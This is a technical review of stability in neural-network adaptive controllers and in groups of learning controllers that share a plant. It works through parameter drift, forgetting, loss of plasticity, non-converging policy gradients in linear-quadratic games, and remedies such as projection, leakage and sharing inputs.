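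The theorem of Patil and colleagues guarantees that the tracking error goes to zero if ideal weights exist, the designer knows a bound on their size, and the plant has the form x' = f(x) + u. In a plant of this form, the control input acts immediately on every state variable, which rules out an actuator with its own lag. The form is the nonlinear counterpart of the simple plant x' = ax + u, for which no gain was too high. *CNN-based End-to-End Adaptive Controller with Stability Guarantees* (2024) tests another neural controller on a plant of the same nonlinear form.

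Patil and colleagues compared a residual network, which has shortcut connections between layers, with an ordinary one. They ran 10,000 simulations with random initial weights and compared the best run of each type. The best residual run did 64 per cent better. This shows how well the method can perform, but a safety assessment would need the worst runs.

Earlier laws of this kind guaranteed good tracking but not a correct model of the plant. Patil, Griffis and colleagues (2023), in *Simultaneous Online System Identification and Control*, proved that the weight errors also end up within a fixed bound. Identifying the weights usually requires persistent excitation of J, which, as Hart and colleagues point out, nobody can check while the controller runs. Their method stores past data and so needs only finite excitation. It keeps recalculating the stored records because they go out of date as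 J changes with the weights. In simulations it approximated the unknown function 41 to 74 per cent better than the baseline, with similar tracking. The theorem requires a known bound on the disturbance.

### A theorem that includes unmodeled dynamics

Li (2026), in *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems*, proves a result that covers many neural networks and does allow unmodeled dynamics. At each step the controller refits the model to all past data, with the parameters confined to a bounded set. It then applies the input that should bring the next output to its target. The part of the plant that the model omits may be as large as

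δ × (1 + size of recent outputs and inputs)

and the loop remains stable on average if δ is below some threshold. A lag much shorter than the sampling interval could meet this condition, which fits Rohrs's finding that slow sampling prevented some of the instability.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the network grows. The bound on the lasting tracking error contains the term δ^(4/(d+2)), where δ is the size of the unmodeled part and d is the number of parameters. For a network with 100 weights, making δ a hundred times smaller reduces this term by only about a sixth. Li also notes that a larger network may fit the plant better but lower the threshold for δ, and leaves the size of this effect to future work. Adding neurons can therefore make the loop less tolerant of the approximation error that remains.

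Li gives an example of why the parameters need a bounded set. The model is

y(next) = u − 2y·b(y − θ)

where b is a narrow triangular bump, equal to 1 at zero and to 0 beyond a distance of a quarter. The true θ is 0, y starts at 1, and the target is 0.

1. With no data yet, every θ fits equally well, and the estimator happens to choose θ = 1. The model then predicts y(next) = u − 2, so the controller applies u = 2.

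2. The real plant has no bump at y = 1, so y becomes 2.

3. This rules out θ = 1, but θ = 2 fits the data perfectly, because a bump at 2 has no effect at 1. The controller applies u = 4, and y becomes 4.

The output doubles at every step, although each model fits all past data exactly. Limiting the estimator to values of θ between −10 and 10 stops the growth at 16, and limits of ±1,000 stop it at 1,024. As with Tsakalis's bursts, the output can grow larger when the allowed set is larger. The example doesn't show that such growth is likely, because the estimator makes the worst possible choice among many perfect fits, but it does show that a good fit to past data doesn't prove a controller is safe.

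### Flights and simulations

Neural-Fly adapts only the last layer of its network. *Self-Supervised Meta-Learning for All-Layer DNN-Based Adaptive Control with Stability Guarantees* compares a similar last-layer controller with one that adapts every layer. For the comparison, a 42-gram quadrotor flew three laps of a figure of eight about a metre across, in the wind from two fans.

| Controller | Typical position error (cm) |
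|---|---|
| All layers adapt | 5.3 |
| Last layer adapts | 6.6 |
| Direct disturbance estimate, no network | 7.0 |
| Network pretrained without practice in adapting | 7.9 |
| Conventional PID controller | 8.7 |

The all-layer law includes both leakage and projection. Its leakage improves on the simplest form by pulling the weights towards their pretrained values instead of towards zero. In the two-variable plant, leakage towards a gain of 8 would avoid the bursts that leakage towards zero could cause, because the loop is stable at that gain.

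The proof also assumes that the network's output is bounded, which a designer can ensure by clipping it. The clipped network then adds at most a bounded disturbance to the fixed controller's loop, so the state stays bounded regardless of the weights. The controller can still perform badly, however. If the neuron in the earlier example could contribute at most 2 units of input, its growing weight would cause a permanent oscillation with an amplitude of about 0.3.

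Three laps are too few to reveal a slow drift. The quadrotor did have a lag that the theorem omits, because a separate loop had to tilt the aircraft before it could produce a sideways force. The paper says the speed of that loop limits performance, but the test did not vary it.

Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, simulated an unstable plant with a cubic term:

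x(next) = 1.05x + 0.15x³ + u + noise

A fixed controller ran throughout, and a network with eight hidden neurons added a correction. The network was first trained on 150 samples of small movements, for which the cubic term hardly matters, and was then used on large ones. When the network's weights were frozen, the loop diverged in 64 of 100 runs. The table covers the other 36.

| Controller | Mean squared tracking error |
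|---|---|
| Fixed controller alone | 0.20 |
| With frozen network | 0.12 |
| With online network, clipped gradients | 0.004 |
| With online network, very slow learning | 0.71 |
| With online network, fast learning without clipping | 19.3 |

The last row resembles the old fast-adaptation failure. The simulation kept the state within ±5, so an average squared error of 19.3 means the plant spent much of its time near those limits. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the clipping and how much from the learning speed. Very slow learning also did worse than no learning, so slow learning alone is not a safeguard. Averaging theory requires the loop to be stable at each fixed setting of the weights, and the frozen runs suggest that the loop often wasn't.

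In a separate comparison, Lippi's conventional MRAC controller had an error of 0.006, nearly as low as the best network's. Its model had no cubic term, so a small error persisted, but it remained bounded.

Lippi's plant had noise but no actuator lag, delay or sensor offset. Two quadrotor studies examined lag, though neither adapts a neural network. *Robust H∞ Controller Design For INDI-Controlled Quadrotor Using Online Parameter Identification* (2026) estimated the motors' properties in flight. The aircraft behaved much as simulations predicted while the actuator time constant was below 40 milliseconds, but became poorly controllable above that. *Actuator-Aware Observer Inputs for Cascade ADRC of Quadrotors Under Rotor Lag* (Dao, Le and Nguyen, 2026) simulated two fixed-gain controllers that included a model of the rotor lag. Their position errors were 17 and 19 millimetres, against 66 for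 a PID controller, but they tolerated less additional lag and delay than it did. A controller can therefore lose robustness in exchange for accuracy even without learning, and testing only accuracy would not reveal the loss.

There seems to be no published test of an online neural controller on the plant from the Rohrs counterexample, but the simplest case can be calculated. It adds one tanh neuron to the controller in the run with a constant disturbance of 3. The feedback gain stays fixed at its initial value of 0.65, while the neuron's weight starts at zero and adapts without any repair. The total gain reaches the stability limit of 17 after about 800 seconds, practically the same time as for the original law. Projection would prevent this if the cap were low enough, as in the theorem of Hussain and colleagues for a single adapted gain.

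### Regularisation, clipping and early stopping

Some of machine learning's methods for keeping weights under control are nearly the same as the repairs of the 1980s. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) matches the methods to the repairs. The last column of the table adds what changes when the method operates inside a feedback loop.

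| Adaptive control | Machine learning | Difference in a running loop |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights | It keeps acting after the error has gone, and may pull a gain below its safe range |
| Dead zone | Early stopping | A dead zone lets adaptation restart when the error grows; early stopping usually ends training |
| Projection | Projected gradient descent | The allowed set must be safe for the plant |
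| Normalisation by signal size | Step sizes scaled by past gradients, as in Adam | Dividing by a small gradient speeds up weak, persistent drift |

Leakage and L2 regularisation add the same term to the update. Engineers use regularisation to prevent overfitting and judge it by the error on new data, whereas they use leakage to stop disturbances from making the parameters drift and judge it by whether the loop stays stable. A penalty tuned to reduce error on new data may therefore be much too weak or too strong as leakage.

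Gaudio and colleagues also describe a difference between ordinary regression and control that matters more than the choice of repair. In regression, a wrong weight changes the prediction error at once, so the gradient points the right way. In a control loop, the effect of a wrong weight first passes through the plant. The same update is then provably stable only for certain plants, such as those with a strictly positive real error transfer function, and in others it may move the weights the wrong way. Regularisation doesn't correct the direction, and success in offline training is no evidence that a control loop is free of this problem.

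Gradient clipping limits the size of each update, so it protects against sudden large errors but not against drift. In the one-neuron example, the gradient never exceeds about 0.02 while the weight is drifting, so Lippi's limit of 0.5 would never take effect. Adam, which TEMPO uses, may make the drift worse. A weak error normally causes only slow drift, but Adam makes that drift much faster when there is little noise.

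Researchers have also used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, in adaptive control. Akbari, Griffis and colleagues combined it with an adaptive law that updates every layer and reported 38 per cent less tracking error in simulation (*Lyapunov-Based Dropout Deep Neural Network (Lb-DDNN) Controller*, 2023).

Because the formulas are shared, a neural law can drift under the same conditions as an old one, which are a persistent error and too little excitation. Whether a particular controller fails depends on where the drift leads. *Adaptive observer and control of spatiotemporal delayed neural fields* (2023), which concerns models of brain tissue, includes a simulation in which a constant disturbance made the estimation error diverge, but the control signal appeared to stay bounded.

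A safeguard can limit a neural controller's effect on the loop instead of its weights. Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, point out that switching from one stabilising controller to another can destabilise a loop. They bound how much each neural controller can amplify its inputs, and allow updates only on a suitable schedule or when the state meets a condition. The loop then stays stable after any number of updates, even if each new controller's training stops early. *A Survey on Machine Learning Applied to Dynamic Physical Systems* (2020) describes an older form of multiple-model control that switches between neural controllers and a linear robust adaptive one, and keeps all signals bounded however the networks adjust their weights.

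### Failures without drifting weights

The comparison with 1980 is weakest for frozen networks, because they have no adaptive law that could integrate an error into their weights. Lippi's frozen network failed because its corrections took the plant into conditions absent from its training data. A network with memory can also fail by storing a wrong estimate of the plant in its hidden state. This resembles a wrong parameter in an adaptive controller, although the network may correct the estimate as new measurements arrive.

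Errors can also build up in the system around a frozen network. *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver* (2026) replaced part of a physics simulation with a network. The network was not a controller, but its outputs affected its later inputs. Entropy, which never exceeded 7.8 in the real data, reached 62, and the simulation crashed after about 550 steps. With limits on individual variables, it still crashed at about the same step, because the error had spread across the whole state. Projection worked in the old examples because the failure involved only one or two known gains. Limiting a few quantities may not help when a network can fail in many directions at once.

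### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

A network that keeps learning can lose what it learned earlier. Suppose a controller models the force x³ as wx, with a single weight w. While the plant operates near x = 2, the best value of w is 4. When the plant returns to x = 1, the controller predicts a force of 4, but the real force is 1. A larger network could represent both regions, but updates based only on the latest data may still change weights that both regions share. Lippi, whose online network updated from one sample at a time, warns that such a network fits its current surroundings and forgets the rest. Forgetting does little harm in a simple repeated movement, but it could matter for an exoskeleton that switches between walking and standing.

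Unlike parameter drift, forgetting can happen even when the signals are informative, if they come from one region for a long time. Lippi suggests replaying stored data from other regions during training. *Neural Barriers* (2026) instead keeps a queue of three small networks. Each round of training adds a new network and removes the oldest, and the controller combines their outputs, giving older ones less weight. This protects recent knowledge from the latest update, but anything learned more than three rounds ago can still be lost. If the plant changes, both methods also preserve outdated knowledge for a while.

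The opposite problem is loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can happen to ordinary deep networks over a long series of tasks. Recursive least squares has a similar weakness if it never discounts old data, but the causes in a deep network are more varied.

One possible cause is drift in the inner layers. The update for a weight that feeds a tanh neuron is proportional to the slope of tanh at the neuron's input. The slope is 1 at an input of 0 but only about 0.01 at an input of 3. If the weight drifts far enough to keep the input near 3, it learns about a hundred times more slowly than it would with an input near 0. The controller may look stable for months, since its weights hardly move, and then respond too slowly when the plant changes.

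Dohare and colleagues restored plasticity by continually resetting a small share of little-used neurons. In a running controller, a reset must not make the control signal jump. The new neuron causes no jump if its outgoing weight starts at zero, but removing the old one can still change the signal, and a stability proof for the adaptive law would also have to cover that change.

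## What happens when neighbouring controllers also learn?

A controller that learns alone on an unchanging plant collects data about that plant. If its neighbour also learns, the data also reflect the neighbour's behaviour at the time, which may since have changed. Coupled loops can destabilise each other even with fixed gains, but learning adds another way for this to happen, because each controller can respond correctly to its own data and still make the pair unstable.

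Suppose two controllers act on the same scalar plant:

x(next) = 1.2x + u₁ + u₂

Each uses u = −Kx with its own K. From its latest log, each estimates how x evolves apart from its own input, then chooses the K that would bring x to zero in one step. If controller 2 has gain K₂, controller 1 estimates a coefficient of 1.2 − K₂ and sets K₁ to that value. (The numbers here and in the other worked examples below come from the equations, not from published studies.)

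1. Both gains start at zero. Each controller estimates 1.2 and raises its gain to 1.2.

2. Together they change the coefficient to 1.2 − 2.4 = −1.2. The state swings from side to side and grows by 20 per cent at each step.

3. From the new log, each controller estimates 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 and sets its gain back to zero.

4. The coefficient returns to 1.2, and the cycle repeats.

Every estimate is exact for the log it came from, but the plant is unstable in every period. If only controller 1 updates, the coefficient falls to zero and controller 2 has nothing to correct. Updating together also works if each controller makes only half of the change calculated from its log. With N controllers, this fraction must stay below 2/N, so ten controllers would each have to make less than a fifth of the calculated change.

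Exploration causes a different problem, because the noise that one learner adds to its input reaches its neighbours as a disturbance. Suppose each learner needs probing noise with a variance one quarter that of the total disturbance reaching it, and each neighbour's noise arrives at half its original amplitude, and so a quarter of its variance. If the ordinary disturbance has variance 1, a lone learner needs a probing variance of 0.25. In a group of nine, each learner needs 0.5, because noise from its eight neighbours doubles the disturbance variance. In a group of 17, no amount of probing is enough, because any increase in everyone's probing variance raises the required variance by the same amount.

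Two learners can also mislead each other by probing at the same moment. If a learner's own input has an effect of 1 and its neighbour's has an effect of 0.5, the learner will estimate its own effect as 1.5 when their probing signals are identical and 0.5 when they are opposite.

### Gains that never settle

A linear-quadratic game extends the linear-quadratic regulator to several controllers that share a linear plant but have separate quadratic costs. At a Nash equilibrium, no controller can lower its cost by changing only its own gains. In *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) asked whether learning would lead to such an equilibrium. Each of their controllers uses policy gradient, repeatedly changing its gains in the direction that lowers its own cost, given the others' current gains.

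With a single controller, this method finds the optimum from any stabilising start. With several, Mazumdar and colleagues prove that the gains can settle only at a Nash equilibrium. They then searched for plants where learning moves the gains away from the equilibrium. Each plant had two state variables and two controllers, each with two gains. For each choice of costs and input effects, they drew 1,000 random plants, computed an equilibrium of each and checked whether gains that started near it returned. In 0 to 25 per cent of the plants, depending on the costs and input effects, almost every nearby start led away from the equilibrium. If such a plant has no other equilibrium, the gains have nowhere to settle.

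When the learning process was run on two of these plants, starting within 0.25 of the equilibrium, the gains moved away from the equilibrium and then kept circling it. On one plant, the published figures imply that the distance at first grows by about 1 per cent per update, so it doubles in about 66 updates. Smaller steps would slow this movement but not reverse it, so slow adaptation, which removed several of the single-loop failures described earlier, does not remove this one.

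The gains never settled on the cycles, but the costs stayed finite, so the plant was stable at each setting of the gains. The plants were random, so the results can't be used to estimate how often real neighbouring controllers would cycle. Two of the reported findings are also hard to reconcile. When controller 2's input did not directly affect the first state variable, at least 5 per cent of plants had a repelling equilibrium at every cost setting, but a search over a range of input effects that includes this case found no repelling equilibria.

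Convergence proofs exist for narrower classes of games. *Policy Optimization finds Nash Equilibrium in Regularized General-Sum LQ Games* (2024) cites proofs for controllers with identical dynamics and costs, and for finite runs with suitable noise in the system. The paper itself adds a regularising term to the costs. A different learning rule reached an equilibrium every time in the numerical experiments of *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2024).

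In *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, Chu, Gao and Zhang (2026) proved convergence for learners whose models leave out the other learners. Each learner uses much the same method as Simchowitz and Foster's single learner, with exploration noise that weakens over time and increasingly long periods between updates. It fits each new model only to data from the latest period.

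The model is wrong, but it can still lead to the right gains. In the shared-plant example, the estimate 1.2 − K₂ includes the neighbour's behaviour, so controller 1 computes its best response to the neighbour's latest gain. The controllers' exploration noise biases this response, but the bias shrinks as the noise decreases.

The theorem has two demanding conditions. Each round of best responses must shrink the distance to the equilibrium by a fixed proportion, whereas in the shared-plant example the distance stays the same. Every combination of permitted gains must also keep the plant stable, which excludes the main danger in a physical system by assumption. In simulations by Chu and colleagues, the learners oscillated persistently when the equilibrium was unstable, and the state exploded when some permitted gains were unsafe.

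Even when the conditions hold, learning can be slow. In a simulated market with two firms, the error shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth root of time, so halving the error meant running the simulation for about 16 times as long.

### Regret when the neighbour reacts

Barakat, Lazarsfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances*, extend policy regret to several learners by holding the neighbours' recorded inputs fixed. But a real neighbour might have acted differently if the learner had. Consider two coupled loops:

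x₁(next) = u₁ + 0.8u₂

x₂(next) = u₂ + u₁

Controller 1 is meant to bring x₁ to 1, and its cost at each step is (x₁ − 1)² + 0.2u₁². Controller 2 is meant to hold x₂ at zero, so it learns to apply u₂ = −u₁. If both adjust their inputs by gradient descent, they settle at u₁ = 2.5 and u₂ = −2.5, like a heater and an air conditioner working against each other in adjoining rooms.

| Input u₁ | Controller 1's cost if u₂ stays at −2.5 | Its cost if the neighbour reacts |
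|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 4.8 | 0.83 |
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Controller 1 has no regret, because 2.5 is its best choice if the neighbour's input is held fixed. Under that assumption, switching off would have made its cost six times as high. In fact the neighbour would have switched off too, and the cost would have been a third lower. Controller 2 has no regret either, so both learners can meet their individual guarantees while the pair wastes most of its effort.

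Learners with a common goal can have the same problem. *A Regret Minimization Approach to Multi-Agent Control* (Ghai, Madhushani and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which two learners choose numbers x₁ and x₂ and share the cost (x₁ − x₂)² + 0.1(x₁² + x₂²). They switch together between 1 and −1, and the cost is 0.2 each time. Each learner has negative regret, because the cost would have been 1.1 if it alone had stayed at zero, but the cost would have been zero if both had stayed there.

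Ghai and colleagues solve this by giving each learner a straight-line approximation of the cost, based on the cost's slope at the current point. In the example, the slope is 0.2 at 1 and −0.2 at −1. The approximate cost is 0.2 per step for alternating and 0 for staying at zero, so each learner now has positive regret, which it can reduce by moving towards zero. Ghai and colleagues prove that the group's regret against the best joint policy is at most the sum of the individual regrets, plus small terms.

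The plant must be known, the learners must share one convex cost, and the disturbances must not depend on what the learners do. After each step, the learners exchange their inputs but not their policies or observations. In a fully measured linear plant, this lets each learner calculate the external disturbance and base its adaptive input on that alone. Its neighbours' inputs would then have been the same if it had used a different policy, so it is justified in holding them fixed.

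### When learners cannot observe each other's inputs

Barakat and colleagues study learners of the kind described earlier, which keep a fixed feedback gain and adapt only the weights on past disturbances. A learner that cannot observe its neighbours' inputs counts them as part of the disturbance, and this can turn the weights into feedback gains. Take the plant

x(next) = u₁ + u₂ + w

where w is always 1, the fixed gains are zero, and each learner multiplies the latest disturbance it recovers by a weight M.

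1. A learner on its own recovers w. The weight M = −1 cancels it, and no weight could make the loop unstable, because w does not depend on the input.

2. With two learners, learner 1 recovers w + u₂. But u₂ depends on what learner 2 recovered one step earlier, which included u₁.

3. The weights are now part of a feedback loop. If both equal M, the pair is stable only for M between −1 and 1.

4. A constant disturbance pushes both weights towards −1, which is the edge of the stable range.

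At M = −0.9 a deviation halves in about seven steps, and at −0.99 in about 69. Projection does not prevent this, because the algorithm's permitted set includes weights of −2. Barakat and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the weights does not by itself limit the inputs, and their theorem for this case assumes that all inputs stay bounded.

The problem disappears if each learner can observe the combined effect of the others' inputs. It can then recover w itself, and in the example x becomes (1 + M₁ + M₂)w, which is bounded for any permitted weights. For N learners over T steps, the bound on each learner's regret also falls from roughly N²√T to N√T. The regret theorem requires fixed gains that stabilise the plant both individually and together.

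Barakat and colleagues also prove that learners that all share the same cost can follow a moving equilibrium by taking small gradient steps at the same time. The average squared gap shrinks in proportion to 1/T if the total change in costs and disturbances stays bounded. The learners need the gradient of the shared cost, which may require knowing one another's current policies.

### Neural controllers side by side

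Older work on decentralised adaptive control allowed strong, unknown coupling without communication. Panagi and Polycarpou, in *Decentralized Adaptive Approximation Based Control of a Class of Large-Scale Systems* (2008), give each subsystem three small neural networks in which only the last layer adapts. One network approximates the subsystem's own dynamics, another approximates the effect of its input, and the third counteracts the coupling.

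The third network cannot predict the coupling, because the controller does not measure its neighbours. Instead, the proof uses the inequality 2pq ≤ p² + q² to split terms that multiply the errors of two subsystems into separate terms for each. Each controller then only has to outweigh a function of its own error, which the third network learns. The controller damps that error strongly enough to make up for the disturbance it causes in other subsystems.

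The coupling must enter at the same point as the control input, and its size must be bounded by a function of the subsystems' tracking errors alone. If the networks could represent every function exactly, all tracking errors would go to zero. Because real networks leave an approximation error, the design adds a dead zone based on the local tracking error. The designer must know a bound on the total approximation error, part of which grows with the control input. Under these conditions, the tracking errors spend only a finite total time outside the dead zone.

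Panagi and Polycarpou simulated two subsystems that followed different sine waves while both controllers kept learning. Tracking was much better than with the networks switched off, and the errors stayed inside the dead zones after about 80 seconds. The early control inputs were large.

The simulation does not quite meet the theorem's conditions. The chosen dead zone allows a total approximation error of about 0.09, but the coupling reaches about 12 even when both subsystems track perfectly. The function that the third network must learn therefore jumps from about −12 to 12 at zero error, and a smooth network cannot match this jump to within 0.09. So the method worked in a case that its proof does not cover. The model also has no actuator lag.

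### Tests in which several controllers keep learning

A test addresses this question only if at least two controllers keep learning during it. If engineers train controllers together and then freeze them, a test shows whether the finished policies are compatible, not whether learning side by side is safe. The coordinated controllers at the Fadhili gas plant could have been frozen or still learning.

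Trials on physical plants with several live learners are hard to find. The tests in the table are all simulations.

| Study | System | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Market with two firms and a slowly adjusting price | Firms learn with or without knowing total output | Knowing it brought them within 1% of equilibrium about six times sooner |
| Barakat and colleagues | Plant with two state variables and three controllers, over 500 steps | Controllers do or do not observe the others' combined effect | Observing it gave slightly lower costs and steadier behaviour |
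| Ghai and colleagues | Aircraft with several actuators, one of them disabled | Separate learners or a single learner for all actuators | Under a randomly wandering disturbance, the single learner's run diverged, but the separate learners stabilised the aircraft |

The market simulation gives the clearest evidence about learning itself, because the firms updated their policies at least 100 times in each of 200 runs. It also showed some tolerance of a wrong model, since the firms' linear policies still came close to the equilibrium when demand was mildly nonlinear.

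In the three-controller simulation, the fixed gains accounted for the fast initial improvement, and its 500 steps are too few to rule out slow drift. In a simulation with five controllers, performance worsened as the loop's stability margin shrank. Neither the market nor these plants included unmodeled lag.

The aircraft result is mainly about tolerating faults. The single learner calculated costs from the inputs its policy would have chosen, including one the disabled actuator could not deliver. The separate learners used the inputs the actuators actually applied. When there is no fault and learning is slow, the two methods are almost the same.

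### Remedies

Learning at different speeds and taking turns both give a controller a nearly fixed neighbour while it adapts. In *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019) prove convergence for a nested scheme in which one player adapts to the other's current policy before the other takes its next step. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) proves convergence for a leader and a follower that update in sequence.

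Both proofs cover only zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and neighbouring controllers rarely have exactly opposite goals. Mazumdar and colleagues point out that the repelling equilibria they found cannot occur in zero-sum games, so the proofs deal with an easier case. The cycling controllers used equal step sizes, so those runs do not show whether different learning speeds would have helped. The theorem of Chu and colleagues allows irregular update times, but it still requires its two stability conditions.

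Sharing inputs has the best support, with proofs and simulations from both Ghai's and Barakat's groups, although the proofs require a known plant. Publishing the total output worked in the market simulation because it turned the other firm's exploration from noise into useful data, but the faster version has no convergence proof. In all these schemes, controllers learn about an input only after it has acted. They could also announce their probing in advance so that neighbours could avoid probing at the same time. This would prevent the biased estimates described above, but there seem to be no proofs or simulations of it for live learners.

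A proof and simulations in Narendra's work on linear plants, described earlier, support sharing reference trajectories, but the proof does not cover deep networks.

Joint testing can reveal problems that separate tests miss. Barakat and colleagues give the example of the plant x(next) = u₁ + u₂ with a gain of ¾ in each controller. Either controller alone multiplies the state by −¾ at each step, which is stable, but together they multiply it by −1½. Separate tests can also reject a pair that works. If the plant is x(next) = 2x + u₁ + u₂ and the gains are 0 and 2, the first controller fails on its own, but the pair brings the state to zero in one step.

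A joint test of controllers that learn while running would have to cover the combinations of gains they might later adopt. Ten controllers with ten possible gains each have ten billion combinations. No published procedure seems to solve this problem, either by proof or in simulation.

Limiting how much each loop can amplify a signal, as in the small-gain theorem, could make it unnecessary to test every combination. *Decentralized adaptation in interconnected uncertain systems with nonlinear parametrization* uses a condition of this kind for two adapting systems. If each loop amplifies signals at most threefold and passes a quarter of its output to the other, a disturbance returns at no more than 3 × ¼ × 3 × ¼ = 0.56 of its original size, so it dies away whatever the controllers learn within those limits. The update rules of Saccani and colleagues keep a similar limit on a neural controller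 while it changes, but their result covers only a single loop. To use it for neighbours, designers would have to agree on a limit for each controller before learning starts.
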